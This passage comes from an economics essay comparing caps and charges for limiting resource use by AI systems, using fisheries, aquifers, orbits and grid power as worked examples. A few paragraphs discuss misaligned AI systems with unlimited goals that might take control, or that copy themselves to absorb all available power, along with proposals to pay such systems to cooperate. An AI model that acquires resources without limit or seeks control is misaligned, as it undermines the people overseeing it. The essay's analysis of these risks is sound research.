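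For a fishery like herring, where cost depends on the catch and not on the stock, Jensen and Vestergaard derive the same formula as Weitzman and conclude that his rule about slopes applies. If boats also spend money looking for shoals, but the size of the stock doesn't affect the cost of each extra tonne, the formula gains a term for the savings from a larger stock. For a fishery like cod, where the stock does affect the cost of each extra tonne, the formula becomes so complicated that they can't say which instrument is better.

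Hansen and colleagues, including Jensen, later found a mistake in the conclusion about herring. A fish stock can replace only a limited number of fish each year, so there is a largest catch it can sustain, say 50,000 tonnes a year. If the catch is still worth more than it costs at that point, and future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is to catch that amount every year. A quota achieves this even if the regulator has the fishers' costs wrong, but a tax does not. If costs are higher than expected, the fishers catch too little. If costs are lower, they catch more for a while, but the stock shrinks and the sustainable catch falls.

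Jensen and Vestergaard assumed that the average catch would be the same under the tax as under the quota. That can't be true if 50,000 tonnes is the most the stock can sustain and the catch under the tax is sometimes lower. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the quota is always better in this case. This is roughly what we would expect from the slopes, since the loss from catching more rises very sharply once the stock can no longer replace what is caught.

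A cap can also limit fishing effort, such as days at sea, instead of the catch. Jensen and Vestergaard mention work by the economist Danielson, who found that effort limits are better if the main uncertainty is about the stock, and catch limits are better if it is about how many fish a given effort will bring in. One advantage of an effort limit is that boats usually catch more in the same number of days when fish are plentiful, so the catch adjusts to the stock somewhat as it does under a fee. An effort limit would work poorly for herring, because boats can still fill their nets when the stock is low.

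### Uncertain prices, availability and enforcement

Prices and catching conditions also change from year to year. Hannesson and Kennedy (2003), in *Landing Fees Versus Fish Quotas*, simulated a fishery whose stock grows partly at random and compared yearly profit under fees and quotas meant to leave a given number of fish in the sea. When stock growth was uncertain and the regulator had only imprecise estimates of it, the fee did better, as in Weitzman's model. When the price or availability of fish was uncertain, the quota could do better.

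This can happen in the simpler version of the example, without capacity costs. Suppose the regulator knows that the stock is 100,000 tonnes, but the price of fish turns out to be $30 a tonne higher than expected for one season. The ideal stock to leave falls from 60,000 tonnes to 50,000. Under the $60 fee, the fleet keeps fishing until only 30,000 tonnes remain, while the quota still leaves 60,000. The loss is $600,000 under the fee and $150,000 under the quota. If the high price lasted, fish left in the sea would also be worth more in later seasons, so the fleet should leave more than 50,000 tonnes and the fee would do even worse.

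Availability has a similar effect. If cold water sends the fish deeper for a season, they cost more to catch, and a fleet that pays a fee will stop early, as if the stock were small. The fee works well when a high cost of catching fish means that few are left, but badly when the cost changes for other reasons.

In practice, a regulator will be unsure about both the stock and the price. If the starting stock in the example is equally likely to be 20,000 tonnes above or below expectations, and the price and the stock vary independently, the fee is better than the quota only while the typical error about the price is below about $35 a tonne.

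Hansen and colleagues think the regulator's main uncertainty may instead be about how much fishers catch illegally. They list estimates of illegal landings that range from 11 per cent of the catch in an Australian prawn fishery to 22 per cent for North Sea plaice. These estimates are rough. The one for North Sea cod is 18 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent.

Under a quota, fishers first land everything they are allowed to and then keep fishing illegally until the risk of a fine outweighs the profit. The total catch therefore depends on how much they fear the inspectors, which the regulator doesn't know. Under a fee, fishers hide part of the catch until the expected penalty for hiding another tonne reaches the fee. They land the rest legally and stop fishing when the profit on the next tonne falls to the fee. Weak enforcement leads them to hide more fish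 but doesn't change how many they catch.

Hansen and colleagues prove that a fee is always better than a quota if this is the main uncertainty. They assume that penalties are the same under both rules and that fishers spend nothing on hiding their catch, and they say both assumptions could matter. The result also requires enforcement strong enough that fishers land at least some of their catch legally. If hiding a tonne always costs less than the fee, nobody will pay the fee and it won't limit the catch.

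Fees have done well in several of these models, but there is little real experience to settle the argument. Jensen and Vestergaard cite a survey that found individual quotas in about 55 fisheries and taxes in none.

### Which AI resource uses resemble a fishery

The fishing models apply to AI acquirers only if the acquirer's costs rise as the resource becomes scarce. Then a charge can limit the taking even when the rule-setter doesn't know how much there is. Otherwise, a charge gives the acquirer no reason to stop when the stock runs low.

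A fishing fleet run by AI is the most direct case, but AI could also change the fishery itself. A system that combined sonar readings and catches from hundreds of boats could probably estimate the stock much better than a single fisher can, which would resolve part of Hansen and colleagues' doubt. The same system might also make the last cod almost as easy to find as herring. Suppose that in the example the profit on the next tonne was still $60 when 60,000 tonnes remained, but fell by only 25 cents for every thousand tonnes removed instead of $1. The $60 fee would still leave 60,000 tonnes if the regulator had predicted the price of fish correctly. But if the price were only $5 higher than expected, the fleet would fish until 40,000 tonnes remained, compared with 55,000 before. Better search technology could therefore make a fee much riskier, even though the fishers would know more about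 the stock.

Groundwater in some places is similar to a fishery. A data centre that pumps its own cooling water has to lift it farther as the water table falls, so its pumping costs partly reflect the state of the aquifer. Under a charge, the company would then pump somewhat less in a dry year. But the electricity for pumping probably costs little compared with what the water is worth to a data centre, and a company that buys water from a utility at a fixed rate may not notice any change. In both cases, the stock could fall a long way before the company took less, which makes a cap safer.

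Ore in asteroids or on the seabed also costs more to extract as companies use up the richest and nearest deposits. If there is more ore than expected, a company would take more under a charge, and should, because more would be left for others. Ore doesn't breed, however, so leaving it matters because someone else can use it later. Uncertainty about the quantity of ore therefore favours a charge, while uncertainty about its price favours a cap, for the reason given earlier. Whoever sets the rule would have to judge which uncertainty is larger.

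Low Earth orbit is harder to classify. The unknown stock is the number of satellites that can safely share an orbital band. A launch costs the same whether that number is high or low, so a charge on launches wouldn't by itself make a company stop sooner in a band that can hold only a few. A company with a few hundred satellites might hardly notice the crowding it caused. If SpaceX launched the full Starmind network, though, most of the satellites at risk in those bands would probably be its own, so its losses would rise as the orbits filled, much as a fishing fleet's costs rise when fish become scarce. But it would discover the limit partly through collisions, after the satellites were already up, and the debris could stay in orbit long after SpaceX stopped launching.

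## How steep the two curves are when the acquirer is an AI

Companies that run AI systems use electricity, water, orbital space and computing power. The slope of the harm, d, differs among these resources and sometimes from hour to hour. The slope of the marginal value, v, depends on the acquirer, and may be much smaller for a system that can copy itself than for a fishing fleet.

### Where harm rises steeply

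One of Weitzman's examples of steep harm is a river that pollution makes just unfit for swimming. One more unit of pollution does great harm at that point, but little well before it, or well after it, when people have already stopped swimming there. In his military example, a country gains a lot from the last bit of defence that neutralises its opponent's offence, and much less from any more. He thinks prices are a poor tool in such situations, and in emergencies generally.

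Harm also rises steeply where many activities depend on each other. Suppose a large manufacturer gets fewer specialised ball bearings than it planned to use. It loses far more than the price of the missing bearings, because the machines and materials that should have gone with them stand idle. If it gets too many, the extras just sit in storage. A reserve of spare bearings only changes the point at which the shortage begins. Weitzman expects this effect to be strongest for goods that are far from the final consumer and hard to replace, and he exempts food crops, which go more or less straight to the people who eat them.

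The curve usually flattens over a longer period, because people find substitutes. In the extreme case, anyone can buy or sell any amount of the good elsewhere at a fixed price. An extra unit taken then costs others that price, however many units the acquirer has already taken, so d is zero.

### Harm that builds up over years

Some harms depend on what has accumulated over many years. Carbon dioxide is the standard example, along with hazardous waste and pesticides in groundwater. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) adapts Weitzman's model to this case. The acquirer's gain still depends on what it does this year, but the harm depends on the total stock.

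When harm depends on accumulated use, one year's use hardly changes the marginal harm, which is the harm of one more unit. Suppose 2,000 units have accumulated, acquirers add at most 20 this year, and marginal harm is proportional to the total. The year's use then raises marginal harm by at most 1 per cent. Marginal harm would rise by $10 over those 20 units only if it were already $1,000, and at that level the rule-setter would probably want almost no use at all. Newell and Pizer conclude that the marginal harm curve for a large stock either looks very flat over one year or is high enough to justify stopping nearly all use. They estimate that price controls on greenhouse gases would yield several times the expected net benefits of quantity controls.

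Three things weaken this case for charges. The first two are slow decay and a low discount rate. In Newell and Pizer's formula, a multiplier on d accounts for the years in which an error lasts. If the slope of the harm doesn't grow over time, the multiplier is

Ω = (1 + r)/(1 + r − s²),

where r is the discount rate and s is the fraction of the stock that survives from one year to the next. The fraction is squared because the loss from an error grows with the square of its size. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, Ω is about 2.6 if a fifth of the stock disappears every year, and 21 if none of it does. A curve that looks flat within one year can therefore still favour a cap if the harm is nearly permanent.

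The third is that a surprise in one year tends to continue into the next. Under a fixed charge, each year of unexpectedly high demand would add more to the stock than expected, and the errors would accumulate instead of cancelling out. Newell and Pizer include a second multiplier for this.

Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, think economists still underrate persistent surprises. Their example is an invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions. Companies will use the invention in later years too, so future emissions will be lower than expected, and a tonne emitted today will do less harm because it joins a smaller stock. The surprise therefore moves both curves in the same direction. The effect is larger when an invention spreads slowly, because the fall in future emissions is then large compared with the fall in this year's costs. Karp and Traeger accept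 that the harm curve for carbon is nearly flat, but they still find that quotas are better than taxes under some plausible assumptions and worse under others that are equally plausible.

This is the correlation from the previous section with a new cause, and it can favour a cap even when harm is flat. Something similar could happen with AI. If a new kind of model makes computing more valuable this year, it will probably do so next year too, when more companies have adopted it. Those companies will then launch more satellites or pump more water, so each unit taken today uses up room in a resource that is about to become more crowded.

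### Thresholds that nobody can locate

An accumulated stock can also have a tipping point, which seems to favour a cap. In *Climate Change Catastrophes*, Pizer (2003) tested whether it does, using a model of the world economy and climate. In his earlier simulations, damage rose smoothly with temperature, and the best price policy gained nearly $350 billion, compared with $70 billion for the best quantity policy. He then made the damage rise abruptly above three degrees of warming. In one version, six degrees of warming cost 45 per cent of the world's output, up from about 5 per cent in the original.

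The abrupt damage favoured quantity controls, but never by more than 10 per cent of the gain from the price policy. Both policies avoided most of the catastrophe, and doing so was worth much more than any difference between them, though that difference could still reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Pizer also points out that a cap on emissions doesn't cap the temperature, because nobody knows exactly how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause. To be fairly sure of staying below three degrees, the rule-setter has to choose a very strict cap, which usually turns out to be stricter than necessary.

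These results assume that the rule-setter knows where the threshold is. Pizer argues that uncertainty about its location "smears" the sudden rise across a wide range, so that the expected harm rises gradually again. For example, suppose companies pump water from a coastal aquifer, and seawater will enter it and do $50 million of damage if they pump more than a certain amount in a year. If the rule-setter knows the limit is 100 billion litres, it should cap pumping there. If it thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 billion litres, each further billion litres in that range adds a 1 per cent chance of the damage, or $500,000 of expected harm, whether it is the 60th or the 140th. The curve of expected harm from each further litre is therefore flat, and a charge of 50 cents per thousand litres matches it exactly.

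Felipe Calero's proposal to match caps to threshold risks, covered in a later section, would therefore work best where scientists can roughly locate the threshold. Where they can't, a rule-setter that cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average might still want a cap.

### Electricity, water, orbits and computing power

Weitzman shows that if the shocks to different resources are unrelated, a rule-setter can choose between a cap and a charge for each resource separately. Measuring the slopes could overturn any of the judgements that follow.

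Electricity has a steep harm curve for a few hours a year and a fairly flat one the rest of the time, because supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. On a mild night, an extra megawatt drawn by a data centre costs other people little more than the fuel, but on a hot afternoon when every power station is running, it may force the operator to disconnect someone. Weitzman notes that a shortage does much more harm if some people go completely without than if everyone gives up a little, so d also depends on how the operator shares out the cuts. A cap on what a data centre may draw in peak hours and a charge at other times would fit this pattern. Over several years, utilities can build more power stations, which flattens the curve. The carbon from those power stations adds to a very large stock, so its harm curve is nearly flat within a year.

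For water, the steepness depends on the source. A river in a dry summer can fall below the level that fish or a town's intake pipe needs, much like Weitzman's river that becomes unfit for swimming. A large aquifer is a stock, and one company's pumping in one year rarely changes its level much. But many aquifers refill very slowly, which makes the multiplier Ω large.

Satellites and debris accumulate in orbit as carbon dioxide does in the air, but the harm from a single year's launches is flat only if the stock is large compared with a year's additions. One of Newell and Pizer's general conclusions favours price controls, but they make an exception when the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow. The working satellites now in orbit equal only about a year and a half of launches at the average rate SpaceX needs to meet its first Starmind deadline. To meet the second, it would have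 to launch more than 130,000 a year. Orbits could therefore become much more crowded within the life of a single rule. At high altitudes, where debris can stay up for centuries, Ω is also large. Both facts favour a cap. The number of satellites at which collisions would start to cause further collisions is also a threshold, but it would add more to the case for a cap if anyone knew the number precisely.

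Computing power, unlike orbital space, is owned and traded. If an AI company rents more servers in a large market, other users pay slightly more, and the marginal harm to them is nearly flat. In the short run, however, chip factories can't expand, and a company that buys most of a year's output leaves others short of chips. Weitzman considers how to divide a fixed supply of a good such as petrol. If the amount is known, he thinks the best policy is to hand out ration tickets and let people resell them. A company can also do a separate kind of harm through what it does with its computing power. If a model becomes dangerous above a certain amount of training, the location of that threshold is probably as uncertain as the locations of climate thresholds.

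### An acquirer that can copy itself

An AI system that could copy itself might not face the limits that make each extra tonne of fish worth less to a fishing fleet. If the thousandth copy does the same work as the first and can sell it at the same price, the marginal value of electricity to the system falls very slowly, and v is close to zero.

Suppose a company runs copies of an AI system on a shared grid (the numbers here are invented). The first megawatt it draws is worth $100 an hour after costs, and each further megawatt is worth 10 cents less, so v is 0.1. The first megawatt does $20 of harm an hour to other users, and each further one does 40 cents more, so d is 0.4. The best cap is 160 megawatts, and the best charge is $84 per megawatt-hour. Now suppose each megawatt turns out to be worth $10 an hour more or less than the rule-setter expected.

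| Shock to value | Ideal use (megawatts) | Use under the cap | Use under the charge | Hourly loss under the cap | Hourly loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 180 | 160 | 260 | $100 | $1,600 |
| −10 | 140 | 160 | 60 | $100 | $1,600 |

A mistake in the charge does the same kind of damage. If the charge is $1 too low, the company draws ten more megawatts. If v were 0.01, the same mistake would add 100 megawatts, and if v were zero, the company would take all the power on the grid whenever the charge was even slightly below what a megawatt was worth to it. The cap doesn't require this precision. Weitzman notes that a price can't control a quantity unless some hidden fixed factor eventually makes costs rise.

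He also distinguishes smooth curves from those made of flat stretches joined by corners, which occur when a producer has only a few ways of doing something. On a flat stretch, a cap's advantage over a charge is unlimited, and at a corner the two work equally well. A company that fills identical server halls might follow such a curve. Each new hall earns as much as the last until the company has used every available grid connection. Until then a charge controls its expansion badly, and afterward a charge is unnecessary because the company can't expand at any price.

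The acquirer can also change v. *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* finds that, under a price, firms choose a cost structure that exaggerates the swings in their activity, so nobody can pick the better instrument from the slopes alone. Suppose that σ² is 100 and d is 0.4, and that a company facing a charge buys equipment that lets it expand and shrink four times as easily, which lowers v from 1 to 0.25. Its average gain from adjusting (σ²/2v) rises from $50 to $200 an hour, which gives it a reason to buy the equipment. But the extra harm (dσ²/2v²) rises from $20 to $320, so the cap replaces the charge as the better instrument. Under a cap, the company would not have had this reason to buy the equipment. AI companies can probably make this kind of change more easily than most, for example by writing software that moves work between data centres.

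### How strongly demand responds to price

If customers soon have enough of what the copies produce, the price of the copies' work falls and v is larger. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the $84 charge in the electricity example is the whole price of a megawatt. At 160 megawatts, v is then 84/160 divided by the elasticity, so a v of 0.1 corresponds to an elasticity of about 5. The cap is better whenever the elasticity is above about 1.3.

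Published estimates for computing are mostly below that. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three studies of cloud computing. One finds an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013. A more recent one finds averages from 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, and another finds about 0.5. For AI models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one. Those estimates come partly from users who switch between companies offering the same model, so demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price. If these figures applied to the electricity example, v would be between about 0.44 and 1.05, and a charge would be slightly better than a cap. Other costs, such as chips, would raise the full price of each unit and so raise v further.

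The averages hide big differences among users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, finds demand inelastic overall. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists move to whatever is cheap. The study also finds some evidence that total token use rises when a model becomes very cheap. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts, but does not estimate, that demand will become less elastic as more of it comes from uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. If so, v would rise, and charges would become safer.

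These numbers are weak evidence about an AI acquirer for three reasons. First, they measure responses over months, while companies may take years to reorganise their work around cheaper AI. Second, they describe whole markets. One company selling into a large market can grow a lot before the price of its product falls, so its v is smaller than the market's. Third, the customers in these studies are people and firms buying a service, and a system that spent its earnings on more copies of itself might respond far more strongly.

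### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI system's goals could also affect v. If its preferences were linear, meaning it valued every unit of a resource equally however many it had, v would be zero. If its preferences were satiable, meaning it wanted only a fixed amount, v would be large near that amount, and the choice between a cap and a charge would hardly matter, as with a fleet that has few boats.

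Many useful systems could be satiable. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training an AI to act well doesn't inevitably make it try to optimise the whole world. It says that at roughly human level, an agent that cares only about the quality of its code should work as well as one with unlimited aims, and that companies will prefer the limited agent because it is less risky. The post concedes that these reasons weaken as systems approach superintelligence.

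Some proposals assume that even misaligned systems can have satiable preferences. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving AI systems some of the things they want when this takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the systems behaving dangerously. Refusing needlessly would turn a cooperative relationship into a hostile one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that payments on the order of 10 cents a day could persuade a risk-averse misaligned system to cooperate, though it gives practical and moral reasons for paying more. Risk aversion is closely linked to falling marginal value, because a system that values its second dollar much less than its first has little reason to gamble a small, safe income on a chance of seizing a lot.

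The main objection is that a system may have many goals at once. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if even one of those goals has no limit, the system's demand for resources has no limit either. A person can get enough oxygen, but someone who also wants to improve the world will always have a use for more resources. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* accepts part of this worry. It warns that satisfying the goals that need few resources might in some circumstances leave more ambitious goals to drive the system's behavior, and that systems much more powerful than humanity would still pose a high risk of taking control.

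The objection is right about what happens without a rule, but a system with a mixture of goals doesn't respond to a charge quite as a purely linear one does. Suppose that a system's first megawatt is worth $200 an hour to it, that the value falls steadily to $30 at the hundredth, and that every megawatt after that is worth $30 because of one goal that it can never satisfy. Under a charge of $35, it stops at about 97 megawatts. Under a charge of $25, it never stops. A charge limits such a system only if it is higher than the value of each extra megawatt to the unlimited goal. The rule-setter would have to know that value, and even the system's developer may not. A cap of 100 megawatts limits the system either way. Both results assume that the system obeys the rule and pays what it owes, and a later section covers how well today's agents keep to budgets.

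### Ten acquirers or one

So far there has been one acquirer. With several, the errors under a charge can partly cancel out, because one company takes more than expected while another takes less. Weitzman worked out how much this helps when n similar producers supply the same good. In the notation used here, his formula is

Δ = σ²/2v − (dσ²/2v²)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Here v is the slope for all the acquirers together, σ² is the variance of each one's shock, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the shocks of any two acquirers. When ρ is 1, the bracketed term is also 1, so the formula is the same as for a single acquirer.

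In this version of the depleted fish stock example, v is still 1, d is 4 and σ² is 100, but ten fleets share the stock. Under the charge, each fleet catches one tonne more than average when its value is $10 higher than expected, and one tonne less when it is $10 lower. If the fleets' values rise and fall together, the total catch varies by ten tonnes and Δ is −$150 a day, as before. If their values vary independently, the total typically varies by only about three tonnes. The extra harm then falls from $200 a day to $20 and Δ is +$30, so the charge is better than a cap even though the harm curve is four times as steep as the value curve.

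The charge has this advantage partly because fleets with the most to gain on a given day catch more, whereas separate caps hold every fleet to the same catch. If the fleets could trade their caps, they would get most of this benefit under a total cap too. Weitzman notes that when comparing charges with caps, many producers who can trade can be treated as one. In the example, the charge is $30 better than ten fixed caps but $15 worse than a tradable total cap. A later section covers trading.

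The fleets don't need to be very similar for fixed caps to be better. With ten acquirers and these slopes, a correlation above one sixth between the acquirers' shocks is enough. If each shock has a shared part and a part of its own, the shared part only has to account for more than a sixth of the variance.

Copies of one AI model that belong to one company and work in one business have almost the same shocks to how much they gain from another unit of the resource. If customers want more of the product, or an update makes the model better at the job, every copy becomes more valuable at once. These copies count as a single acquirer, however many there are. When different companies use the same model, for instance to manage hospitals and to route ships, the copies' gains are less closely correlated because each business also has good and bad years of its own. An improvement in the model would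 still raise the value of computing to both companies.

Demirer and colleagues find evidence for both possibilities. Most firms concentrate their use on one model, so firms that rely on the same model would tend to do well or badly together. But no single model dominates across all uses, and demand for more capable models varies widely from one use to another. Models from different developers may also be correlated, since they often run on the same kinds of chips and improve at similar times. A correlation of one sixth seems easy to reach for companies that all sell AI services, and harder for companies that use AI in otherwise separate trades.

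Copies of an AI could also all make the same mistake. If ten thousand copies overestimated what a resource would earn them, they would all take too much on the same day under a charge, and no independent judgement would offset the error. Human captains in a fleet presumably make more varied mistakes.

### When the slope itself is unknown

Nobody has yet observed how an AI system that could copy itself freely would respond to a charge. Weitzman found that uncertainty about how strongly the acquirer responds favours caps (see the second section). He writes that charges can be a disastrous choice far more often than caps can. The loss from using a charge grows without limit as v approaches zero. The loss from using a cap becomes very large only in the unusual case where v and d are both close to zero and d is the smaller.

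Even a small chance of a very low v can make a cap the better choice. Suppose the rule-setter isn't sure what kind of acquirer the AI company on the shared grid is. In both cases the 160th megawatt is expected to be worth $84 an hour. If customers limit the company's growth, v is 1, and a charge is better than a cap by $30 an hour. If the company can expand by copying its system, v is 0.1, and the cap is better by $1,500 an hour. The cap is therefore better on average if the second case has a probability of more than about 2 per cent.

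The published elasticities suggest the first case for today's users, but they don't firmly rule out the second. A rule-setter could learn more by starting with a cap and watching how the acquirer responds when the limit changes. It could also learn from a charge, but through large swings in use, and on a crowded grid or in a crowded orbit those swings would be the harm it was trying to prevent.

This argument still needs a probability for each case, and a rule-setter may have no good basis for choosing one. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, drops the assumption of a single probability distribution for the costs and damage of carbon emissions. He judges each policy by its expected result under the least favourable of several plausible distributions. He finds that the best permits are strictly more efficient than the best taxes when uncertainty about slope is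 severe, the opposite of the usual advice on carbon.

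## Which instrument fails more gracefully in the worst case

Failing gracefully could mean any of four things. The first is having a low expected loss, averaged over everything that might happen, which is the measure Weitzman's comparison uses. A more cautious rule-setter might look only at the worst outcome and choose the instrument that makes it least bad. Another might minimize the largest possible regret, the gap between what an instrument achieves and what someone with hindsight would have achieved. The fourth is letting other people know in advance how much of the resource will be taken. A cap does this, but nobody knows how much the acquirer will lose under it. With a charge, everyone knows the price of each further unit but not how many units the acquirer will take.

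These tests can favour different instruments. Suppose the AI-run fleet fishes a stock for which v is 1 and d is 1.5. The first tonne is still worth $100 and does $20 of harm. The price of fish and the harm per tonne are each $10 higher or lower than expected, and all four combinations are equally likely. The best cap is 32 tonnes a day, and the best charge is $68 a tonne.

| Price of fish | Harm per tonne | Daily gain with hindsight | Daily gain under the cap | Daily gain under the charge |
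|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | $720 | $640 | $715 |
| Low | Low | $1,280 | $1,280 | $1,155 |
| High | High | $1,280 | $1,280 | $1,155 |
| High | Low | $2,000 | $1,920 | $1,995 |

The cap is better by $25 a day on average, and its largest regret is $80, compared with $125 for the charge. But the worst day turns out better under the charge, because the fleet catches less when fish are cheap. A cannery that had to plan its shifts would prefer the cap regardless of the averages, since under the charge the catch could be either 22 or 42 tonnes.

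The instrument with the lower expected loss can also be the one with the largest regret. In the previous section's electricity example, customers probably limited the AI company's growth, but the company might have been able to expand by copying its system. If there is a 1 per cent chance that copying is possible, the charge is better than the cap by about $15 an hour on average, but its largest regret is $1,600 an hour, compared with $100 for the cap.

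### Weitzman's remark about disasters

Weitzman's 1974 paper compares prices and quantities by their expected gains, but he also wrote that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". Either a nearly flat value curve or a very steep harm curve is enough to make a charge disastrous, while a cap is disastrous only with an unusual combination of slopes. He concluded that planners who don't know the slopes well will often prefer quantities as the more conservative choice, because they are better for avoiding very bad mistakes.

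The remark counts types of situation, not how common each type is. A rule-setter with good evidence that each extra unit of use does about the same harm faces little risk from a charge. Losses that are unlimited in theory are also limited in practice, since a company can't draw more power than the grid has. Still, the warning probably applies more to AI systems that can copy themselves than to most of the producers Weitzman was writing about.

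### What a cap wastes

A cap can also fail, by leaving much of the resource unused when it turns out to be far more valuable than the rule-setter thought. We can compare the two errors using the plentiful and depleted fish stocks from the second section. The rule-setter has already set either a cap of 64 tonnes or a charge of $36 a tonne for the plentiful stock, and either a cap of 16 tonnes or a charge of $84 a tonne for the depleted one. The rule-setter expected the price of fish to move by $10, but it moves by $50.

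| Stock and price | Ideal catch | Catch under the cap | Catch under the charge | Ideal daily gain | Daily gain under the cap | Daily gain under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, $50 higher | 104 | 64 | 114 | $6,760 | $5,760 | $6,698 |
| Plentiful, $50 lower | 24 | 50 | 14 | $360 | −$63 | $298 |
| Depleted, $50 higher | 26 | 16 | 66 | $1,690 | $1,440 | −$2,310 |
| Depleted, $50 lower | 6 | 16 | 0 | $90 | −$160 | $0 |

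When the price is high and fish are plentiful, the cap leaves 40 tonnes a day in the sea that were worth catching. That costs $1,000 a day, about 15 per cent of what the fishery could have yielded, while the charge loses only about $60. When the stock is depleted, waste under the cap costs $250 a day, but overfishing under the charge costs $4,000. That is more than the whole fishery was worth, so not fishing at all would have been better.

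If the estimate of harm is right, a cap that turns out too tight can't do worse than leaving the resource untouched, because each unit the acquirer takes is worth more than the harm it does. A charge that turns out too low can do worse, because the acquirer may take too much. If marginal value and marginal harm are both linear, total harm exceeds total value once the acquirer takes more than twice the ideal amount.

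If the price collapses, the charge is the safer instrument for both stocks. Under a cap the company pays nothing for the harm, so it keeps fishing as long as it makes any profit. Under the charge it catches little or nothing, and the error stops growing once the catch reaches zero. Orbital data centres could turn out to be more or less valuable than expected, so it is hard to say which failure matters more for them.

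Whether the waste is permanent also matters. If a cap leaves ore in an asteroid, the ore will still be there when the rule-setter raises the cap, and an uncaught fish may breed. The loss is then mostly a delay, although people who needed the metal in the meantime go without it. Unused grid capacity is lost for good, because nobody can use last night's spare megawatts today. Overuse can also do permanent damage, for example if a fishery collapses.

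### When the rule-setter doesn't know who does the harm

Zi Yang Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, drops the assumption made so far that every unit does the same harm, whoever takes it. In his model, users differ in how much of a good they want and in how much harm each unit they take does to others. The regulator knows how much people want the good and the average harm per unit, but not which users cause the harm. It can choose any payment schedule based on how much a user takes, including charges that rise with use, and it judges each schedule by the lowest total gain it could lead to.

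For example, suppose ten companies pump cooling water for AI data centres from the same coastal aquifer. The first unit a day is worth $100, after costs, to the one large company and $10 to each of the nine small ones, and each further unit is worth $1 less. With no rule, the large company would pump 100 units a day and the small ones 10 each. The rule-setter knows that the harm per unit, averaged over the ten companies, is $2. But one company's wells might be so close to the sea that they do all the damage, at $20 a unit.

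Under a $2 charge, the large company pumps 98 units and the small ones pump 8 each. Under a ceiling of 80 units per company, the large one pumps 80 and the small ones still pump 10 each. The last column of the table shows what someone could achieve if they knew where the harm came from and could charge each company separately.

| Source of the harm | Daily gain under the $2 charge | Daily gain under the ceiling | Best possible daily gain |
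|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large company | $3,470 | $3,650 | $3,650 |
| All ten companies equally | $5,090 | $4,910 | $5,090 |
| Only one small company | $5,270 | $5,050 | $5,400 |

The ceiling has the better worst case. Kang proves that no other payment schedule improves on a ceiling when the regulator knows nothing about who does the harm. Raising the charge to $20, for instance, wouldn't help. The large company would pump 80 units, as it does under the ceiling, but the small companies would stop pumping, and the worst-case gain would fall by $450.

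The proof starts from the fact that a company's harm to others doesn't affect its own profit. No payment schedule can therefore get companies to reveal how harmful they are, and under any schedule a company that wants more water takes at least as much as one that wants less. Kang then imagines an opponent who sees the schedule and distributes the harm among the companies in the worst way that fits the known average, μ. The opponent assigns it all to the heaviest users. The harm, averaged over all companies, is then

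μ × (the largest amount that any company takes).

The schedule affects this worst case only through the largest amount. Restricting the smaller users would give up value without reducing the worst-case harm, so the best policy is to limit the heaviest users and leave everyone else alone. In the example, raising the ceiling by one unit adds $20 to the worst-case harm for the ten companies together, so the ceiling should be 80, where the large company's next unit is worth $20.

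If the rule-setter knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit, the opponent can't assign all the harm to them. The worst it can do is spread the harm evenly, and then a uniform charge equal to the average harm is best. The rule-setter can set this charge without knowing how much companies want the water. If heavier users tend to do more harm, the original worst case is still possible, so a ceiling is best again.

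Either pattern seems possible for AI. The company that wants the most computing power may also be training the most dangerous models. But a large data centre operator may have better cooling than a small one, and so do less harm per unit of computing. A regulator justifying a charge on Kang's grounds would need evidence of the second pattern.

In a supplement, Kang applies the same argument to a problem like Weitzman's, with one industry and uncertain costs and benefits. He assumes that every unit of pollution does the same harm, the case where Weitzman's formula most clearly favours a price. He still finds that a fixed quantity is best if the regulator doesn't know how the shocks to cost and benefit are related.

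In the fishing example, suppose v is 1, every tonne caught on a given day does the same harm, and that harm averages $20. With a $20 charge, the fleet catches 90 tonnes when the price of fish is $10 above average and 70 when it is $10 below. With a cap, it catches 80. The cap produces an average gain of $3,200 a day, however price and harm are related. The charge produces $3,250 if they are unrelated, but only $3,050 if each tonne does $40 of harm on high-price days and none on low-price days. If that pattern is reversed, the charge produces $3,450. The cap therefore has the better worst case, though the charge does better in the other two cases.

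### Developers who are too optimistic or can't pay

A charge works only if it changes what the acquirer wants to do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine two reasons it might not. The quantity in their model is the number of people using an AI system, and each user adds to a harm that falls on everybody. Nobody knows how large the harm is, and developers generally expect it to be smaller than the regulator does.

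Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a system. The regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system will do $1 billion of harm, so it expects $100 million of harm and wouldn't approve the release. The developer thinks the chance is only 2 per cent. If the law makes it pay for any harm, it expects to pay $20 million and releases the system.

Limited liability has a similar effect even when the two agree about the risk. If the developer accepts the 10 per cent figure but has only $300 million to lose, it expects to pay $30 million and still releases the system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) explain in an earlier version of the paper that developers ignore any damage above the most they can be made to pay.

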